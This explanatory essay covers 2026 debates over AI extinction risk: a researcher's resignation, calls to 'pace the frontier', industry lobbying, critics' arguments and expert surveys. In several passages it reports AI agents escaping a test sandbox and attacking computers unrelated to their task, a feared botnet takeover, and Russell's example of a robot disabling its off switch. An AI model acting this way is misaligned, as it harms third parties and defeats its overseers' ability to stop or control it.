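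Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rose with seniority.

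These posts are good evidence of what some well-informed people believe, and that Anthropic had no finished plan. They are weaker evidence for the 10% figure. Hubinger sees current models up close at Anthropic, but nobody has observed a superintelligence, so an estimate about one depends largely on theory.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, called the resignation the main reason the debate about AI safety "broke into the public consciousness" that week. But the Hugging Face incident was still in the news, so Coxon's post was not the only possible cause.

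On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because he claimed only that this could happen, a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

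Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that they should take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
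- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected that some of this would need government help for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China, and to pass a law that would require testing of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

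Amodei rejected the idea of a pause in 2023, and he still thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models would let researchers put an extra year or two to good use.

Three competitors agreed within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for outside evaluators. He accepted that the change would have a downside but thought keeping people confident in American AI companies justified it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the chair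 of Google DeepMind, also agreed.

Other factors besides the essay contributed to this agreement, and Coxon was not solely responsible for the essay. Amodei and senior OpenAI staff had signed the July statement. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause with his staff before the essay appeared and had raised the possibility of coordinating it with rivals. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing and tone more than it affected the executives' opinions.

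Others in the industry objected. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. In August David Sacks, another investor, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

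### The lawsuit and what the companies did next

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's rocket company, alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

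American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, and similar public statements alone don't prove an agreement. But the suit exposes a weakness in Amodei's second step. Companies that agree on a precise, mutual limit would achieve a real slowdown but also give a plaintiff much better evidence. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, had already warned that coordination would raise antitrust problems. A law requiring every company to meet the same limit would largely avoid them.

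The companies have made the most progress on outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations work inside the company. It said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the four organisations would publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

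Agreeing on a pace has been harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It said the company would likely find out how difficult it is to get all frontier developers to agree.

Anthropic then took two steps alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

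Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought it almost worthless. He imagined that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, less than the shortest delay Amodei hoped a slowdown would achieve. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead to a less careful one. That defence is reasonable, but Coxon had described the same reasoning as the trap Anthropic's staff were in.

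### Are the warnings self-serving?

Critics accuse AI companies of using warnings as advertising, and of using them to win rules that shut out rivals. The two accusations need different evidence.

The accusation that such warnings are advertising predates the events of 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. The critics found the timing of the company's warnings suspicious. In June, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Amodei's second essay came out less than two weeks after the shares began trading, and they rose about 8% that day.

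The timing is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic has published warnings about AI for years, so almost any date for a share sale would have fallen near one. The rise in its share price suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, although other news may also have moved the price.

Some employees' warnings are poor advertising, whatever their executives intend. An essay about the awesome power of AI could help sell it, but it is harder to see how Anthropic gained when Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, or when Coxon called it irresponsible. A business that wants a reliable assistant has little reason to be pleased that its supplier's models attacked strangers' computers.

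The accusation about rivals deserves more attention because outside evaluators, security and lengthy tests cost money, and a company with large revenues can afford them more easily than a newcomer can. A requirement to control who uses a model could also rule out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations of this kind in June, when Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made one, arguing that his fears would conveniently crush his competition.

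Anthropic's position in the market supports the suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic also did not sign a joint statement in July in favour of open-weight models. Three days later, it said in its own statement, which Willison quoted, that it had never advocated banning them.

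The simple explanation, that a leading company frightens the government into protecting it from its closest rivals, does not account for those rivals agreeing to a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed while their companies were trying to catch up with Anthropic, and a freeze would have hurt them. They may have had other reasons. Musk's company sells data centre capacity to Anthropic, and OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. All four companies might also benefit from rules that burden smaller developers.

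A bill Anthropic drafted is the best evidence that business interests affect what the company asks for. Politico obtained the confidential text in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. AI companies could have paid the evaluators who judged them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the bill would have overridden some state laws.

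Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reported the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put proposals the company had published in June into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised revisions.

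The draft damages Anthropic's claim to put safety first, but it fits poorly with the accusation that the company wants to use regulation against its rivals. A company with that aim would have asked for strict rules, whereas this bill would have made it hard for the government to block anyone's model. It looks more like an ordinary attempt by a large company to keep regulation light and predictable, or a compromise that Anthropic thought Congress might pass.

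By the end of November Amodei had taken a stronger position in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Criticism of the draft may have pushed him in this direction, although an essay is a weaker commitment than a bill.

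Defenders of the insiders reply that some of them gave up jobs or money. Hinton left Google, Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his wealth, and Coxon left the industry. These sacrifices make it unlikely that the insiders were speaking for their employers' benefit. The sacrifices are weaker evidence that the warnings are correct, since people also give things up for mistaken beliefs. Resigning also does not always remove a financial interest, because former employees often keep shares.

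Amodei defends his company similarly, saying that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that it sometimes does the right thing despite the sacrifice, but added that at other times it does not, and sometimes it has little choice.

The most useful test of a company's warning is whether the company accepts a disadvantage that its rivals avoid. A leading company that delays alone lets others catch up, whereas a coordinated slowdown protects its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore counts in its favour, provided that it would otherwise have begun training earlier. METR's staff are better placed than the public to check this. OpenAI's pause in August counts for less because the company began training a stronger model within weeks.

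Private lobbying is another good test, because a company that uses safety mainly for publicity will ask for less in private than in public. Anthropic did badly on this test in October. Its next draft will show whether the five principles remain intact in legal language, especially the 60-to-90-day wait, which would burden Anthropic more than almost anything else on Amodei's list. If Anthropic fell behind a competitor and still wanted everyone to slow down, that would also suggest its concern is sincere, since a freeze would then protect the competitor's lead.

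## Who disputes the warnings, and on what grounds?

Insiders who warn about AI may be sincere and still be wrong. Some critics of the warnings expect engineers to keep AI under control as they have other dangerous machines. Some think society adopts technology too slowly for AI to cause a sudden catastrophe, and others think talk of extinction shields companies from scrutiny of the harm they already do. Investors and chip makers add that slowing AI development would itself cause deaths. These critics often disagree with each other about which laws to pass.

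### Engineers who think the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build AI that understands the physical world. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). He gave his reasons in Seoul that month, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Outside mathematics and software development, he said, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, without a superhuman system suddenly appearing and taking over. He thinks AI development, with suitable safety standards, is safer than building jet aircraft.

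LeCun's best argument is the jet comparison. It depends on engineers being able to learn from accidents, which Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would prevent. Engineers are more likely to get that chance if each system is only slightly more capable than the last. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly AI will improve, and LeCun's exception for mathematics and software weakens his position on this, because AI research consists largely of both.

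The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will invent the missing pieces themselves as a trope that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. But his argument depends on what researchers do not yet know, so it is a better reason to be uncertain about timing than to be confident that superintelligence is far away.

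In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reported that LeCun blames the rogue agents of 2026 on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test models. A leak explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why they then attacked a company unrelated to their task. A better sandbox also would not help once a company releases the model to customers.

Stuart Russell has used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to answer LeCun's older claim that a machine will not try to preserve itself unless somebody programs it to. The robot earns 1 point for fetching coffee, and a person may switch it off on the way with probability *p*. It earns 1 − *p* points on average if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 point if it disables the switch. A robot that only maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. LeCun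 replied in 2019 that engineers would build safeguards into the robot's goals, but this works only for the dangers they foresee.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Ng wants governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. In 2024, while opposing California's AI safety bill, he argued that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for all three. This is a good argument for most uses of AI, but it is harder to apply to the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had put them into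 a product.

Both men also think openness is safer. LeCun warned in 2023 that if the campaign about existential risk succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe in itself. In 2026, the French site Developpez.com still contrasted his open-source approach with Amodei's call for strict regulation. Open-weight models let outsiders study AI and let small countries and companies build on it without anyone's permission.

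The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to remove that training, so this safeguard is weakest for the models he most wants released.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will transform society, and compare it to electricity. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it gradually and stay in control of it, as they did with earlier inventions.

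"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work and rules around them. A breakthrough at the first step does not remove the delays at the others. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In risky fields, mistakes slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

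Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people who use AI themselves. They would control it with ordinary engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI works against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Further measurements did this for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth.

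Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage wherever it comes from. They want better cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research into how criminals really use AI. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for measures that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models. They argue that such measures concentrate power and leave everyone exposed after a single failure. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds that restrictions gain at most a few months before rivals or open models catch up. They therefore want governments to focus on tasks such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

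The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, wrote the most detailed reply. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, even if hospitals buy software slowly. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies can adopt their own models immediately, so the delays hospitals face would barely affect AI that speeds up AI research. The group also rejects the category of speculative risk. It points out that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early 2020 some people discounted the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The asteroid example arguably helps the group's case, since astronomers urgently studied a speculative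 risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the reply mostly did not address their argument. They think the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and the time real-world experiments take, so a model cannot overcome them by improving its own design. The two sides still support many of the same measures, and the AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

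Events in 2026 cast doubt on one of their premises. The guide restates their thesis as the claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during development. However, the damage was small, and a policy of resilience would call for stronger defences at the target.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts about human ability have held up better so far. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals had led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are close to the limit of forecasting will prove right if the systems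 level off near the human score, and wrong if they pull well ahead. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that charitable gifts are a poor test, because people often give willingly.

Narayanan has since defined the limits of his view more precisely. In July 2026, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. In a September post, he wrote that people would remain in control as long as they had enough points of oversight in AI research, but that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could undermine that control. He called such loops a better target for regulation than computing power.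 He still does not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, but his position on regulation brings him close to Amodei on one concrete rule.

### The case for going faster

Optimists about AI can be advocates too. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed existential risk, technology ethics and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. In an essay that June, he had asked governments to let companies build AI as fast as they can, leave open-source AI unrestricted, and use AI to strengthen defences against its misuse, and he said he thought the greatest risk was that China would win the AI race.

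The basic reasoning behind Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would cause deaths is sound. If AI would one day prevent a million deaths a year, reaching that point a year later would mean a million more deaths, and nobody would see them as victims of the delay. But this assumes that a year without training larger models delays the medical benefits by a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption suggests otherwise. If trials, regulation and hospital routines cause most of the wait, doctors could spend a pause putting existing models to use. A pause could also do more harm than Andreessen's argument implies if discovering a particular cure required a stronger model.

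The argument about China is strongest against one country slowing down alone. It is weaker against a treaty that China also signs, provided each side can verify the other's compliance. It also fits awkwardly with Andreessen's support for open-source AI, because Chinese companies can download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else.

These arguments had powerful supporters in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips AI developers use, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The Pentagon rejected Jacob Coxon's warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

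### Researchers of present harms

The 2023 pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected to the letter within days. The paper had called such models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on AI-made media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter ignored workers whom AI companies exploit, data those companies take without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

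Their main argument is that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software sound like an agent with its own purposes, so people trust it too much and blame it for decisions that companies made. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a voice for the people AI affects most, including migrants, gig workers, artists and the workers who filter disturbing material. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant.

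However, a system can be dangerous without having a mind. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they understood anything. The point about responsibility still holds, and this reply may even strengthen it, since the phrase "rogue AI" draws attention away from the company that built the agents and failed to contain them.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works with Timnit Gebru at the Distributed AI Research Institute, developed the critique in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that predictions of doom and predictions of abundance are both part of the same hype, since both exaggerate what AI can do. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly criticised technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

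In September 2026, Sinha complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI policy, as he thinks they have about once a year since the pause letter. In November, the education writer Audrey Watters rejected Narayanan and Kapoor's label as well, in a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). If AI is normal, people may feel they have to adapt to it, whereas Gebru and her colleagues had insisted in 2023 that society need not adjust to whatever companies choose to build.

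### The distraction argument

Many of these critics say that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Their argument has three premises:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time for AI are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction take up some of what would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more, because they are certain and are hurting people now.

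Conclusion: scientists should stop promoting warnings about extinction.

The first premise is most plausible for legislators, who can pass only a limited number of laws. It is less plausible for research funding, because a new fear can attract donors who would never have funded work on bias.

The second objection is that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020, before the pause letter, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* and found that they thought stories of threat and of miracle cures both distracted the public. The study recorded the scholars' opinions and did not measure the public's attention. Survey experiments have since directly tested whether the warnings have this effect. The AI Futures Project points out that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment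 by at least ten to one at major AI conferences, so present harms have not disappeared from research, although the ratio might have been higher without the warnings.

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. A duty to report incidents, for example, would reveal both a biased hiring tool and an agent that escaped its sandbox. Current harms and extinction risk compete more for headlines than for laws of this kind.

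The third premise concerns urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the fast.ai website the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, challenged its signatories. It argued that the executives among them should close their data centres at once if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This exposes a tension in the executives' position, but a scientist can consistently reply that a danger may be too uncertain to justify a shutdown and still serious enough to be a research priority.

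Critics often add that companies profit from the fear. That may be true, but it does not show whether the danger exists. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspected Amodei, Altman and Musk of self-serving motives but still concluded that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the warnings do less good than the attention they displace would. That depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether warnings help prevent it.

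### *Nature*'s editorial and the "low bar"

The journal *Nature* endorsed the distraction argument in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It said the image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, republished both arguments. Its director, Amba Kak, said that letters by industry leaders were drawing boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

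Later events give the first reason some support. Sinha reported that in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. But warnings that month led rival companies to endorse a slowdown, so alarm can encourage either racing or restraint. Both reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, not whether the risk is real. The economics blog Marginal Revolution complained that *Nature* had dismissed the danger "without engagement".

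The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price made this objection with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The second paper starts from the risk management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100.

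Price suggests holding AI to a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. If AI had that chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 800 lives. By this reasoning, *Nature* could dismiss the risk only if it had grounds to think the probability was even lower. Price argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to judge this, particularly when leading scientists such as Russell disagreed. He takes no position on how likely the catastrophe is, and recommends that researchers work on immediate and long-term risks together.

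This is a very strong argument for taking the possibility seriously and studying it. If the fear turns out to be unfounded, society will have lost some money and some researchers' time, which is little compared with what it could lose if the fear is justified. *Nature* could have asked for more attention to present harms without calling this concern "fearmongering".

Price's principle gives much less support to a ban or a long pause. A restriction is worth having only if the risk it removes outweighs the harm it causes, and that harm may be grave. If a year's delay led to a million deaths, as in the imaginary case above, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 to save as many lives as were lost. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a campaigner who fears extinction can easily assume a larger one, while Andreessen can assume that a pause changes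 nothing or gives China a dangerous lead. LeCun's fear that a few companies will control AI is also a fear of disaster, so Price's principle applies to it too.

The principle can also favor whoever describes the largest catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward should decide what a person does. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But critics dispute those probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model to calculate them from, and that experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

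Price also recommends scepticism towards experts who are overly dismissive of the risk, even those who work in the field. That is reasonable advice when an expert offers no argument. But LeCun and Narayanan give reasons that others can test, and if officials applied the advice to them, no amount of reassuring evidence could end the alarm.

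## Why do AI experts disagree about the risk?

Surveys of AI researchers support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that experts' estimates of the risk differ widely, but the results depend heavily on who answers and how the question defines a disaster.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

The most quoted figures come from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

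The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, and the mean is the total divided by the number of answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%. The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 16%. If the most worried researcher changes 90% to 18%, the mean falls to 8% but the median stays at 5%. A campaigner who quotes the mean and a sceptic who quotes the median can therefore both report the same survey accurately.

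Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. While 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, they split over speed, with 35% preferring slower progress over the next five years, 38% faster progress and 27% the current pace. Scientists who ask for safety funding can therefore fairly say that most of their field agrees, but calls for a slowdown lacked majority support in 2023.

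These answers are now three years old, and the same researchers misjudged how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (open questions with a $1 million reward) in 27 years, or around 2050. By 2025 experts disagreed sharply about when this would happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of it happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter at only 30%. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, came in November 2026. This is a reason to distrust the researchers' dates, but a weaker reason to distrust their extinction estimates, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics without being dangerous.

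Newer surveys use different questions. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). The team concluded that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

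This result is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% leaves out a separate category, "alignment and control", which accounted for another 4% of answers. Still, the result suggests that extinction is not the main concern of most AI researchers.

Two more recent studies asked for probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

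The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The experts on the panel thought the danger depended heavily on how fast AI improves, which is also the main point in dispute between LeCun and the people he criticises.

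| Study | Event | Deadline | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human power | None | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, 10% if rapidly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2030 | Median 0.08% if slowly, 1% if rapidly |
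| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

For 2030, one group of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% and another at 1% or less. Much of that gap could come from different definitions of catastrophe. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, while a loss of $100 billion is about five times the cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, so a very bad year for online crime might come close to it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have pictured different kinds of harm for the same risk. A journalist who reports "a one in five chance of AI catastrophe" without the definition will mislead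 readers, even if the number is correct.

### Where experts and the public differ

Experts differ from the public mainly over AI's benefits. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 American AI experts with the general public in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

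Their own survey had a similar result, with 87% of researchers saying AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, did not expect AI to improve people's lives at all. Yet both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the public. But *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) also found that American AI scientists saw about as much risk as the public and more benefit.

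People can doubt that AI will do them much good and still be less pessimistic than experts about the chance of a disaster. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public gave a 35% chance to an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

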